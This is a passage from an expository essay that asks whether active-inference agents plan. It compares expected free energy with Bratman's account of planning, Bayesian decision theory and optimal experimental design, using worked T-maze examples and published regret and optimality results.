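# Do active-inference agents plan? Expected free energy, "as if" planning and the attribution of goals

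## What active inference is, and what it would mean for such an agent to plan

Active inference is a way of modelling how an agent perceives and acts. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed it, first as an account of the brain. It treats perception and action as inference under a single probabilistic model, in which the agent works out what caused its present sensations and acts to bring about the sensations it predicts or prefers. Researchers have used it to simulate eye movements and handwriting, and some engineers now propose it as a basis for robots. It developed alongside the free energy principle, a much broader claim about how one can describe any system that stays distinct from its surroundings.

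Writers on both subjects use words such as beliefs, preferences, curiosity and planning. They use these words to name either quantities that a program computes or a way of interpreting a physical process. Whether an active-inference agent plans depends a good deal on which of these the writer means.

### Beliefs, surprisal and free energy

Suppose a rat stands at the junction of a T-shaped maze. Food lies at the end of the left or right arm, the other arm holds something unpleasant, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which is which. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) works through this example with an unnamed agent in place of the rat.

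Before the rat has looked anywhere, it has no reason to favour either arm, so it gives each a probability of one half. This probability describes the rat's information, since the food's location is already fixed. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, makes the same point with a number between 1 and 100 written on the back of a classroom blackboard. The students give each number a probability of 1/100, while the teacher who wrote the number knows it is 57. Turning the board round changes the students' probabilities but not the number. Neuroscientists have settled on this reading of probability, and Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, notes that "belief" and "probability distribution" have become interchangeable in the field as a result. A belief in this sense need not be conscious.

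A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce. If *x* is the hidden cause (which arm holds the food) and *o* is what the rat observes, the model is $p(o,x) = p(o \mid x)\,p(x)$. In the maze, $p(x)$ is one half for each arm, and entering the arm that holds the food yields food with probability 0.98. Let the wrong arm yield food with probability 0.02.

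The rat enters the left arm and finds food. The model gave that outcome a probability of 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.5. Its surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of its probability, is about 0.69; an outcome with probability 0.01 would have had a surprisal of about 4.6. Bayes' rule then raises the belief that the food was on the left from 0.5 to 0.98.

With two hypotheses this takes one line. With many it becomes hopeless: de Vries points out that a model with 80 unknown quantities of ten possible values each requires a sum over $10^{80}$ terms. The usual way out is to choose an approximate belief $q(x)$ from some manageable family and improve it step by step. That requires a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

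$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Variational free energy builds on it:

$$F[q] = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(o,x)} = D\big(q(x) \,\|\, p(x \mid o)\big) - \ln p(o).$$

The first expression contains only the generative model and the approximate belief, so one can calculate free energy without knowing the exact belief given by Bayes' rule. The second shows why lowering free energy improves the approximation. Since the divergence is never negative, free energy is never less than the surprisal of the observation, and the two are equal only when *q* matches the exact belief. If the rat finds food on the left and its belief stays at 0.5, *F* is 1.97. At a belief of 0.9, *F* is 0.78. At 0.98, the exact belief, *F* is 0.69, which equals the surprisal.

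The name comes from physics because the formula has the same form as Helmholtz's free energy, but the quantity is different. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) explains that the entropy in *F* measures uncertainty in beliefs about the outside world, and that lowering *F* usually goes with less entropy in the system's internal states and more in its beliefs.

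Variational free energy concerns observations already made, but a rat at the junction has to weigh observations it has not had yet. For that purpose, active-inference papers use expected free energy to score a possible course of action, with lower scores being better. The score is the expected surprisal of outcomes under the agent's prior preferences, minus the expected information gain. Prior preferences are a probability distribution over outcomes that serves as a utility function, so the rat's liking for food is represented as a high probability of food. Authors differ on where this distribution belongs. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep it separate from the generative model and assume that the agent simply has it. De Vries makes it one factor of the generative model, next to the factor that predicts what will happen. This puts what the agent wants and what it expects in one distribution,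 which makes it harder to say which part is the goal.

### A principle about systems, and a method for building agents

The free energy principle starts from physics. Friston and colleagues introduce it with a question: "if things exist, what must they do?" A thing, in their usage, is whatever has a Markov blanket, meaning a set of sensory and active states that separates the system's internal states statistically from the outside. In a single-celled organism the surface of the membrane plays the sensory part, the filaments of the cytoskeleton that move the cell play the active part, and the contents of the cell are internal. For the rat one might take the receptors and the muscles. Writing *η* for external states, *μ* for internal states and *b* for the blanket, the requirement is

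$$p(\eta, \mu \mid b) = p(\eta \mid b)\, p(\mu \mid b).$$

Once the state of the blanket is known, the internal states carry no further information about the external ones. Friston and colleagues use this condition and some assumptions about random motion to derive a description in which the internal states infer the external ones and the active states support that inference.

They call the principle "(almost) tautological" and compare it with Hamilton's principle of least action, which applies to every thrown ball but doesn't explain how to throw one. In their view, only a specific generative model for a specific creature can turn out to be empirically wrong.

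As a method, active inference is a recipe for choosing actions. In van Oostrum and colleagues' version, a designer supplies the generative model and the preferences. At each time step the agent receives an observation and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It then computes the expected free energy of every sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon and draws one sequence at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the sequence's expected free energy rises. In the maze the agent makes two moves, each with four options, so it evaluates sixteen sequences, such as "go to the cue, then to the left arm". Active-inference papers call such a sequence a "policy". Elsewhere in artificial intelligence a policy is a rule that selects an action for each situation or state of belief, so "plan" is the safer word for a fixed sequence.

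This recipe does not require the physics. Kenny complains that people usually conflate active inference with the free energy principle, and he supports this by deriving a working scheme without the principle. His agent predicts its own future sensations by minimising a single Kullback-Leibler divergence. It uses standard approximation methods and does not need expected free energy. De Vries is friendlier to the principle. He describes a "high road" to active inference that starts from physics and a "low road" that starts from the rules of probability, and he regards the two as complementary.

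Perhaps they are, but "belief" means something different on each road. In an engineered agent, a belief is a set of numbers in memory that the program uses to select an action. In a physical system that merely satisfies the principle's assumptions, a theorist has to add a function that assigns a probability distribution to each internal state. De Vries acknowledges that this step "is not forced by the dynamics themselves" and that more than one such function will serve. The designer of an artificial agent chooses the function, but nobody made that choice for a rat, so the theorist needs some other justification for it.

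### Fit, comparison and commitment

People use "planning" for at least three things, and it helps to have a name for each.

In the weakest sense, planning as fit, a system plans if its behaviour suits the future it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action recounts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider crossing a table. The spider directs its legs at getting from one place to another, so its movements have a purpose, at a low level of activity. A rat that follows a scent trail to food also plans in this sense. So does a thermostat, whose behaviour *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes as so elemental as to be trivial. Fit requires no particular internal process, because natural selection or a designer can produce it in a system that never registers an alternative.

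Planning as comparison is more demanding, because the system must represent several courses of action and choose among them before it acts. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) identified two research traditions that had each studied part of this process. Artificial intelligence had studied how to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, while decision theory had studied how to weigh alternatives that were already given. The maze agent does both, though crudely, by listing all sixteen sequences and scoring each one. Unlike fit, comparison requires the agent to represent the options it rejects, so even when the maze agent turns left, some state inside it stands for turning right.

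The philosopher Michael Bratman has long defended an account of planning as commitment. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) writes that "we are planning creatures", meaning that people settle questions in advance and then let the answers govern their later thinking. Intentions and desires must meet different demands. Someone can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is no time for both, but intending both with that knowledge would be a mistake.

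In the architecture that Bratman and colleagues designed, an agent's existing plans have two main roles. They give the agent problems to solve about means. For example, a woman who has decided to read a certain book today has to work out whether to borrow it or buy it. They also screen out options, because the agent normally doesn't consider anything incompatible with its plans. Plans must therefore resist reconsideration, but an override lets the agent reconsider them when something important enough turns up. Plans are also partial, since the details of the distant future are rarely worth fixing. The architecture works this way because agents have limited time to deliberate, and the longer they take, the more likely it is that the world has changed in the meantime.

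The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) collects objections to Bratman's account. If the usefulness of planning gives a person reason to carry out each plan, then even a foolish decision creates a reason to act on it. If it does not, Bratman seems to recommend a habit of mind that will sometimes lead people to act against their reasons. Some philosophers conclude that the supposed requirements of consistency are a myth. These objections mostly concern whether people *ought* to keep their intentions consistent. They count less against the descriptive claim that people have states that work as Bratman describes, which is the only claim that matters for a comparison with active inference.

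The standard active-inference agent does not plan in this sense. As van Oostrum and colleagues note, it carries out the first action of the sequence it has drawn and discards the rest. At the next step it scores all the options again. It may well continue in the same direction, but only because the same options still score well. If two routes are equally good, it draws again at every step until its own movement has broken the tie, whereas a person who picked the left route last night can simply set off along it. Adding a prior that favours habitual sequences, as de Vries does, would make the agent steadier, but it would still consider every option each time. This may not be a defect, since Bratman and colleagues justify commitment by the limits of real reasoners, and an agent that could recompute everything instantly would have much less use for it.

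Having a goal is also a weaker condition than having an intention. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous person playing two video games at once, each with a target to hit. The player knows that the games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible. Trying for both is still sensible, because it raises the chance of hitting one. The player steers towards each target, and if they hit one, they hit it intentionally. Yet they cannot rationally intend to hit both. So a goal can guide an agent's behaviour without being part of any plan the agent has committed to.

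### Four readings of "as if"

Claims about planning in this literature often include the words "as if". In the paper on path integrals, Friston and colleagues write that the active states of certain systems "look as if they comply" with the principles of optimal experimental design and decision theory. They give the example of a fish that seems to an observer to be searching for food. The fish itself, they write, "believes that it is propelled through water" in a benevolent way that delivers food to its mouth. The search that an observer would ascribe to the fish is therefore missing from the beliefs that the theory assigns to it.

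"As if" might express an exact mathematical equivalence. A thrown ball obeys Newton's laws and also follows a path of stationary action, and the two descriptions give exactly the same trajectory. If the claim about the fish is of this kind, it fails only where its assumptions fail. But an equivalence gives no information about mechanism, and physicists do not conclude that the ball is trying to minimise its action. If the equivalence alone were enough to ascribe a goal, we would have to ascribe one to everything that meets the assumptions, including thermostats.

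It might instead signal a useful idealisation. Bratman and colleagues allow that maximising expected utility may be a plausible model of an agent with unlimited resources, but insist that real agents need time to compute. An idealisation is strictly false, but it can be closer to or further from the truth. Calling food the rat's goal would then be a hypothesis, and one could measure how far the rat departs from it.

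The third possibility is an optional interpretive stance. Friston and colleagues call the free energy principle a method for describing behaviour and compare it to the complete class theorem of statistics. As they state the theorem, for any pair of behaviours and preferences there are some prior beliefs that make the behaviour optimal. For example, a rat that always turns left, whatever the cue shows, behaves optimally if it wants food and is certain that food lies on the left. It also behaves optimally if it has no idea where the food is and likes the left arm for its own sake. Its turns fit both descriptions, so the goal depends partly on the interpreter. Friston and colleagues add that whether such a description is apt for the internal dynamics "is a question that cannot be answered", because the internal states are private by construction. They also mention brain imaging and invasive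 recording as ways to get past the boundary around those states, which suggests that the question is unanswerable only for someone who watches from outside.

Finally, "as if" might be a metaphor, in which case we could not infer from it that the agent has goals. There is little textual support for this reading. Friston and colleagues admit to "poetic licence", but they are referring to a comparison with Douglas Hofstadter's idea of a strange loop. Elsewhere they put "thinks" in quotation marks when the thinker is a particle, much as Kenny does with "decide". The quotation marks are weak evidence of metaphor, and the theorems are plainly meant as more than figures of speech.

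Anyone who says that an active-inference system plans therefore has to specify whether the claim concerns fit, comparison or commitment, and which reading of "as if" would justify attributing a goal to the system. Answering one question does not settle the other. The maze agent of van Oostrum and colleagues literally compares alternatives, since anyone can print out its sixteen scores, yet its goal is a table of numbers entered by a designer. For the fish, an exact equivalence might hold and establish fit without showing whether the fish compares anything. The word "plan" makes these claims easy to confuse because, as Bratman observes in a footnote, it can mean either a state of mind or an abstract structure, something like a partial function from circumstances to actions, that we use to describe someone's state of mind. A derivation could supply the abstract structure for a fish without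 showing that the fish is in any such state.

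## Expected free energy as a score for plans, and its relation to experimental design and decision theory

An active-inference agent compares its options by their expected free energy. This score is the sum of two measures, one that statisticians use to choose experiments and one that economists use to choose actions. Proponents see the sum as a common source of curiosity and goal-seeking. But an ordinary utility maximiser that expects to learn also seeks information, so the sum may explain less than it seems to.

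### Two ways to write the score

Write *a* for a plan, *x* for the hidden cause and *o* for the outcome. From its generative model the agent can work out $q(x \mid a)$, its belief about the hidden cause if it follows the plan, and $q(o \mid a)$, the outcomes it should then expect. Its prior preferences are a further distribution, $\tilde p(o)$. For a plan of one step the score is

$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid a)}\big[-\ln \tilde p(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid a)}\big[D\big(q(x \mid o,a) \,\|\, q(x \mid a)\big)\big].$$

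Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, call $-\ln \tilde p(o)$ the cost of an outcome, so the first term is expected cost. The second is expected information gain, the average distance between the agent's beliefs about hidden causes before and after seeing the outcome. These causes can include both the current state of the environment and its fixed features, such as how reliable a cue is.

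The other standard form is risk plus ambiguity:

$$G(a) = D\big(q(o \mid a) \,\|\, \tilde p(o)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q(x \mid a)}\big[H[p(o \mid x)]\big],$$

where *H* is entropy, or average surprisal. Risk is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the outcome would still be if the agent knew the hidden cause.

The two forms are equal because information gain is symmetric. On average, an outcome reveals as much about the cause as the cause would reveal about the outcome, so the information gain equals $H[q(o \mid a)] - \mathbb{E}_{q(x \mid a)}[H[p(o \mid x)]]$. Substituting this into the first form gives

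$$G(a) = \sum_o q(o \mid a)\big[\ln q(o \mid a) - \ln \tilde p(o)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{q(x \mid a)}\big[H[p(o \mid x)]\big],$$

and the sum over outcomes is the risk. The argument assumes that the agent updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule.

A version of the T-maze gives a numerical check. The arm with food now delivers food 90% of the time and a shock otherwise, the other arm does the reverse, and the cue shows without error which arm is which. The rat's preference weights are +2 for food, −2 for a shock and 0 for each of the two cue readings. Exponentiating the weights and dividing each result by the total, 9.52, gives preferred probabilities of 0.776 for food, 0.014 for a shock and 0.105 for each cue reading. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.254, 4.254 and 2.254 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

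For a rat that has no idea where the food is, entering an arm has an expected cost of 2.254 and an expected information gain of 0.368. Subtracting the gain from the cost gives an expected free energy of 1.886. Adding the action's risk (1.561) and ambiguity (0.325) gives the same total. Looking at the cue has the same expected cost and risk but no ambiguity, so its expected free energy is 1.561.

The second form makes it easier to see that an agent minimising risk tries to match its preferred distribution, while a utility maximiser chooses the outcome it likes best. Gottwald and Braun (2020) criticise active inference on this point in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*. Suppose that food and nothing are the only outcomes, with preferred probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and that an animal can choose among three dispensers. The first always gives food and scores 0.22. The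 second is a hopper that a keeper fills on four days out of five, and a visit reveals whether it is full. Its outcomes match the preferred distribution exactly and have no ambiguity, so it scores 0, and the animal prefers it to certain food. The third has a lever that jams at random on one press in five. It gives food as often as the hopper but scores 0.50, because its randomness counts as ambiguity.

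A utility maximiser with the same preferences would choose the first dispenser and be indifferent between the other two. Gottwald and Braun observe that moving randomness from one part of the model to another can change which action scores best, even when the predicted outcomes stay the same. Anyone who infers a goal from a table of preferences should therefore check whether the agent maximises expected utility or tries to match the preferred distribution of outcomes.

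### What remains when one term goes

If the agent has no preferences, each of the *n* possible outcomes has a preferred probability of 1/*n*. The expected cost is then ln *n* for every plan, so the plan with the lowest expected free energy is the one with the highest expected information gain.

In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this criterion for choosing experiments. As *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) describes it, the experimenter picks the design that most reduces, on average, the entropy of beliefs about the quantity of interest. An equivalent version uses entropies of the outcome and favors a design whose result is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if that quantity were known. The two versions are equal for the same reason that the two forms of expected free energy are.

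Without the information term, the agent maximises the average of $\ln \tilde p(o)$, which is expected utility with utility equal to log preference. Conversely, exponentiating any utility function over a finite set of outcomes and normalising the result gives a preference distribution. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) presents optimal Bayesian design and Bayesian decision theory as special cases at opposite ends of a range.

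A designer can reach Lindley's criterion by making the preferences flat, but no finite set of preferences removes the information term. To reach ordinary decision theory, the designer has to delete that term or multiply the preference weights by a number so large that information hardly affects the choice. Multiplying every utility by ten changes no choice in ordinary decision theory, but in active inference it changes how much the agent will give up for information, because the information term stays in nats and doesn't scale with the preferences. The weights +2 and −2 therefore describe both what the rat likes and how much it values information.

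### A quiz scheduler

Some researchers now use expected free energy to run experiments. *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) presents software that chooses which question to ask each participant in an online study. Before each question, the software updates its estimates from all the answers so far and computes the expected information gain and expected utility of each candidate question. It then picks the question with the highest sum of the two, which is expected free energy with the sign reversed.

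Their first experiment included no preferences. The aim was to measure how much each of 200 participants knew about a topic, using a bank of 15 trivia questions whose difficulty was not specified in advance. A right-or-wrong answer can provide at most 0.69 nats of information, and the software stopped questioning a participant once no remaining question was expected to provide more than 0.04 nats. Participants answered 9.9 questions on average. The team also simulated the procedure on an older dataset in which everyone had answered all 15 questions. The procedure kept 96% of the information about the participants' ability with 37% fewer questions, and it did better than asking the same number of questions at random.

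The second experiment added a preference. The researchers wanted to find the questions that best separate participants with a college education from those without, asking each participant five questions. They gave a slightly higher preferred probability to cases where college-educated participants answered correctly and the others did not. Early on, the software often asked questions that turned out to discriminate badly, because there was still much to learn about them. Later it asked only the promising ones. In simulations, it found the best question up to three times as often as an even allocation did. It was competitive with Thompson sampling, a standard method for such problems, but its performance depended on the strength of the preference the researchers had set.

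Few people would say that this software intends to find out what anyone knows about American history; the researchers intend that, and they use the software to do it. Yet the software barely meets the definition of planning as comparison, because it represents the questions it does not ask and scores them before choosing. It looks only one question ahead and recomputes everything after each answer, so it has no commitments in Bratman's sense. A rat has a longer horizon and a body to look after, which may make the software seem too simple a case to teach us anything, but neither difference appears in the formula. If we attribute intentions to the rat and not to the software, we need a reason other than the use of expected free energy.

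Gautheron and colleagues claim only that the score is a useful heuristic. They acknowledge that looking one step ahead is generally worse than planning over the whole sequence, and they value the information term partly because it makes up for some of that loss. The two-step maze shows how the term does this.

### The value of the cue

Suppose the rat makes two moves and the arms are absorbing, so that a rat that enters an arm stays there and receives a second, independent outcome. It can go to the cue and then to an arm, or straight to an arm. We can score each option as a fixed plan, as if the rat's beliefs would not change on the way, or we can include its future belief updates and the choices it would make in response. For expected free energy, the second method is recursive scoring. The table gives the total for each option in nats, with utilities negated so that lower is better throughout.

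| How the rat scores its options | Cue first | Arm first |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, fixed plans | 4.51 | 4.51 |
| Expected free energy, fixed plans | 3.45 | 3.77 |
| Utility, with belief updating | 2.91 | 4.51 |
| Expected free energy, recursive scoring | 2.21 | 3.99 |

In the first row, the rat plans as though it would still be ignorant after seeing the cue. Its second move then has an even chance of food, with an expected cost of 2.25, which is also what the cue costs. Every move costs the same and the options tie. (The tie depends on the weights, which are symmetric around zero.)

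Adding information gain breaks the tie, and the rat goes to the cue. The cue resolves all the rat's uncertainty about two equally likely possibilities, a gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while a first visit to an arm yields 0.37 nats.

The third row has no information term, but the rat still chooses the cue, and by a much wider margin. This rat knows that it will read the cue and then pick the correct arm, so its second move has an expected cost of only 0.65. It wants only to get food and avoid shocks, and it seeks information because it can foresee using it to do so. The cue is worth 1.60 nats of utility to it. If the rat could switch arms after a bad first outcome, the cost of going straight to an arm would fall to 3.23, but the cue would still be better.

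So information-seeking does not require a term for information gain, because an ordinary utility maximiser that expects to learn already visits the cue. The term changes the decision only for an agent that plans as if it will never learn anything, so the second row is best read as a partial correction of the first.

With the repair, fixed-plan scoring can also count the same information twice, because it never updates the rat's beliefs. It credits the plan "cue, then arm" with 1.06 nats, although the rat has only 0.69 nats to learn. If the rat may stay where it is, the best fixed plan is to look at the cue twice, which scores 3.12. A standard agent would not look twice, because it would rescore its plans after the first look and find nothing left to learn. Recursive scoring avoids the problem because it gives no credit for a second look.

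### What the information bonus makes up for

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, generalizes this comparison. The paper uses the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent that acts on a hidden state and sees only signals of it. One can restate any POMDP so that the agent's belief about the hidden state serves as the state. The agent starts with a belief *b*, takes an action *a*, collects the reward it expects under *b*, and moves to a new belief.

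Wei shows that minimising expected free energy over fixed plans is equivalent to solving a decision problem of this kind, but with two changes. The reward is now

$$R(b,a) + IG(b,a),$$

the ordinary expected reward (which is log preference) plus the expected information gain. The beliefs also move differently. In the ordinary problem the next belief depends on the next observation, so an action can lead to several beliefs. In the active-inference problem it leads to exactly one,

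$$b'(x') = \sum_x p(x' \mid x,a)\, b(x),$$

with no observation anywhere in the expression. This is why the planning rat in the maze still gives the left arm a probability of one half after an imagined visit to the cue. It also explains why a fixed sequence of actions can do as well on this score as a policy. If planning ignores observations, a policy has nothing to respond to.

To analyse how much reward an agent loses by planning like this, Wei uses the value of information, a concept from economics that Ronald Howard formalised in 1966 as the amount a decision-maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved. Wei compares three agents. The Bayes-optimal agent maximises reward and takes future observations into account. The naive agent maximises the same reward but plans as if it will make no further observations. The third minimises expected free energy with fixed plans. All three observe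 and update as they go, so they differ only in how they plan.

At any single step, the benefit of taking the next observation into account is at least zero and at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\, IG(b,a)},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which each step's delay discounts it. An observation that carries little information cannot be worth much reward. This is the reason for hoping that an information bonus can stand in for what naive planning leaves out.

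Wei's main theorem puts ceilings on the total shortfall from the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*$, known as regret. With *J* for expected total discounted reward, the ceilings are

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^{\text{naive}}) \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, I,$$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^{\text{EFE}}) \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, I - \frac{C+1}{1-\gamma}\, I.$$

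Here *I* is the average information gain per step under the optimal policy. *C* is an upper bound on how much more often the other agents reach any combination of belief and action than the optimal agent does, and *ε* measures how much worse the optimal agent's choices look to the naive agent. The bounds differ only in the last term. Wei concludes that expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy through its information term.

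The direction of this result seems right and agrees with the maze, but the improvement can be small. With *γ* at 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the subtracted term removes one ninth of the term before it; at 0.99 it removes about one hundredth. The proportional improvement is therefore smallest for agents that give the most weight to distant rewards. Both expressions are also only upper limits on regret, and a smaller upper limit does not prove that the actual regret is lower.

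The assumptions are also demanding. One requires every action to yield at least two nats of expected information at every belief that these agents reach, which is equivalent to narrowing more than seven equally likely possibilities down to one each time. In the maze, an agent can gain only 0.69 nats in total. Wei describes the assumptions as conservative and notes that in many environments the value of information soon falls to zero, after which the three agents hardly differ.

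A further assumption is that preferences are strong enough for the reward an agent gains from a new observation to outweigh, on average, the information bonus it loses by having less left to learn. Otherwise, the bonus can distract the agent. Wei attributes this to the shape of the information term. Ordinary expected reward is linear in the agent's belief, so the optimal agent generally does better the more certain it is. Information gain is concave in the belief, so an agent rewarded for it has a motive to go where it is uncertain, whether or not what it learns will be useful.

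A small addition to the maze produces this. Suppose the rat has one move remaining and knows that the food is on the left. Going there has an expected preference weight of 1.6 and teaches the rat nothing. A panel on the wall hides one of five equally likely symbols, which are unrelated to the food and each have a preference weight of 0. Reading the panel yields ln 5, or about 1.61, nats of information, so a rat that minimises expected free energy reads it and goes without food.

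The bonus can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose reaching the cue is unpleasant and each reading has a weight of −1. A utility maximiser that expects to learn still goes to the cue, which is worth 1.60 to it. The agent that scores fixed plans by expected free energy goes straight to an arm, because its information term gives the cue an advantage of only 0.33. Both mistakes occur because the bonus depends on how much an observation would change the agent's beliefs, while the observation's value for getting food depends on whether that change would lead to a better decision.

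A recursive agent already takes account of what it will learn, so Wei argues that its bonus is just an extra reward for learning and no longer an approximation. The remedy is to multiply the preference weights by *λ*, which is equivalent to dividing the bonus by *λ*. When *λ* is 2, the hungry rat ignores the panel.

Wei's agents know the rules of their environment from the start. For agents that must learn the rules, performance again depends on the weight given to information. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent minimising expected free energy reaches correct beliefs and keeps its cumulative regret bounded if its curiosity coefficient exceeds a threshold. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds, however, that if the weight does not grow with the number of episodes, the agent has a constant probability of ceasing to play the optimal action, after which its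 regret grows in proportion to time. A calibrated version avoids this, but its guarantee is no better than that of an agent that only counts how often it has visited each situation.

### One step ahead and many

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, ask when an active-inference agent does exactly what a reward maximiser would do. Their standard is Bellman optimality. A policy is Bellman optimal if, from every state and at every time, its expected reward is at least as high as that of any other policy. Backward induction always produces such a policy. It finds the best action for every state at the last decision, then uses those answers to find the best actions at the second-to-last, and so on back to the present.

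To compare the two, they convert rewards into preferences by setting the preferred probability of a state proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$, then let $\beta$ grow without limit, so that only the states with the highest reward keep any preferred probability. Their theorems start with an agent that knows how its actions change the world and can see which state it is in. In that setting, the standard scheme, which scores fixed sequences of actions, is Bellman optimal for a planning horizon of one step but not for longer horizons, because it does not coincide with backward induction there.

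The gap exists even without hidden information. Imagine that a left-hand door leads at random to a red room or a blue room, where pressing the button that matches the room's colour always produces food. A right-hand door leads to a room where any button produces food 60% of the time. No fixed sequence that begins with the left door can succeed more than half the time, so the standard agent goes right. An agent that plans to look at the room before pressing a button goes left and always gets food.

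Da Costa and colleagues also prove that a recursive scheme, which scores each action on the assumption that later actions will minimise expected free energy too, is Bellman optimal over any finite horizon, and in the limit it is backward induction. Among actions that earn the same reward, it picks those that leave the widest spread of future states, and so keeps its options open. Both results carry over to problems with hidden states if the agent's inferences are exact. Da Costa and colleagues note that practical versions generally use approximate inference, so their performance depends on how good the approximation is.

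These theorems fit a little awkwardly with Wei's. Raising *β*, like raising *λ*, stops the agent from chasing useless information. But it also makes an agent that scores fixed plans more likely to neglect useful information, because the information bonus was its only reason to look for it. In the maze with the original weights, that agent will accept an unpleasantness of up to 0.33 to see the cue. If all the weights are multiplied by ten, it will accept only 0.03 on the original scale, while a utility maximiser who expects to learn will accept up to 1.60 in both cases. The recursive agent avoids this problem because it values the cue for the food it leads to, and strong preferences then turn it into an ordinary Bayesian decision-maker.

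### Whether it subsumes decision theory

Da Costa and colleagues write that expected free energy "subsumes several decision-making objectives" from statistics, machine learning and psychology. Friston and colleagues make the related claim in their 2025 paper that it underwrites optimal behaviour in the "dual sense" of Bayesian decision theory and optimal experimental design. This is fair as a description of the formula, which contains both objectives and reduces to either one when the other is removed.

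As a comparison of theories it is misleading, because it implies that decision theory leaves out the value of information, which Bayesian decision theory has always included. *Action-BED* (2026) derives experimental design directly from Bayesian decision theory: the experimenter considers the final action, works out the best choice for every possible set of data, and reasons backwards to the experiment with the lowest expected loss. The paper credits Lindley and Philip Dawid with earlier versions. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) also describes the classical aim of design as minimising the loss expected after the best use of the data. In active inference, "expected utility" refers to the special case that leaves out future learning, which is the naive planner in the first row of the table. Few decision theorists would defend it when the agent can learn before its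 last choice.

The claim of subsumption can also be reversed, because expected information gain can itself be derived as a utility. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes how. Suppose that, after seeing the data, the experimenter must state a probability for each hypothesis and receives the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. The average improvement in this score from running the experiment equals the expected information gain. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* concludes more generally that choosing a measure of uncertainty implicitly chooses a set of decisions for which that measure is the right one.

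In the maze, this means rewarding the rat for food, penalising it for shocks, and rewarding it at the end for a good forecast of where the food was. A plain utility maximiser with these incentives has expected losses of 2.21 for going to the cue first and 3.99 for going straight to an arm, up to a constant that is the same for both options. These are the recursive scores in the table. When the hidden cause does not change, recursive expected free energy is therefore expected utility for an agent that also cares about its final forecast. For hidden states that change, Wei points to a known class of decision problems that define rewards on beliefs. Fixed-plan scoring cannot be translated this way, because it can credit the rat with more information than there is to learn.

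Active inference therefore adds the assumption that learning is valuable in itself, with one nat of information worth one nat of preference. The assumption might be a good approximation for agents that lack the resources to plan recursively, which is roughly how Gautheron and colleagues use it. It might also be true of some animals. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore more than pure reward maximisers would, but they add that exploring usually brings more reward in the long run, so decision theory would also predict much of this behaviour. A rat's visit to the cue is consistent with both theories. If a rat regularly gave up food for information it could not use, that would be evidence against a decision-theoretic model in which only food has utility, though a decision theorist could still explain the behaviour by adding a taste for knowledge to the rat's utility function.

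## The view that the most likely paths of physical systems look like planning

The maze agent and the quiz scheduler minimise expected free energy because somebody programmed them to. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and colleagues argue that some physical systems look as if they do the same without being programmed. These systems have a Markov blanket, and their own motion is free of random fluctuations. Friston and colleagues claim that, for such a system, the surprisal of a course of behaviour equals its expected free energy. The system's most likely behaviour would then be the one that best combines preferred outcomes with information about the world.

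The claim is attractive because it doesn't assume a brain, a reward signal or natural selection. If it is right, a physicist working out how a fish is likely to move would arrive at the same score that designers build into active-inference agents.

### The probability of a path

Consider a fish feeding in murky water. The position of its body, the firing of its neurons, the currents and the drifting food together make up the state of one large system, *x*. The derivation starts from a Langevin equation for how that state changes:

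$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega.$$

The flow *f* is the part of the motion that the present state determines, and *ω* is a random fluctuation. Friston and colleagues assume that the fluctuations are Gaussian, vary smoothly in time and do not depend on the state, and that the flow stays the same over the period of interest. Da Costa, one of the co-authors, describes *f* in his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), as what we know about the system and *ω* as what we don't. He starts from this kind of equation because he wants a theory of living things to be consistent with the rest of physics. Such equations are the basis of statistical mechanics, and classical mechanics is the limit in which the fluctuations become infinitesimally small.

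The equation gives every possible history of the system, or path, a probability. A path is likely if it needs only small fluctuations to produce it. The action of a path is its surprisal, which apart from a constant is

$$\mathcal{A} = \tfrac{1}{4}\, \omega \cdot \Gamma^{-1} \omega,$$

where *ω* now stands for all the fluctuations that the path requires and 2Γ is their covariance. The path of least action requires none, so along it the system simply follows the flow.

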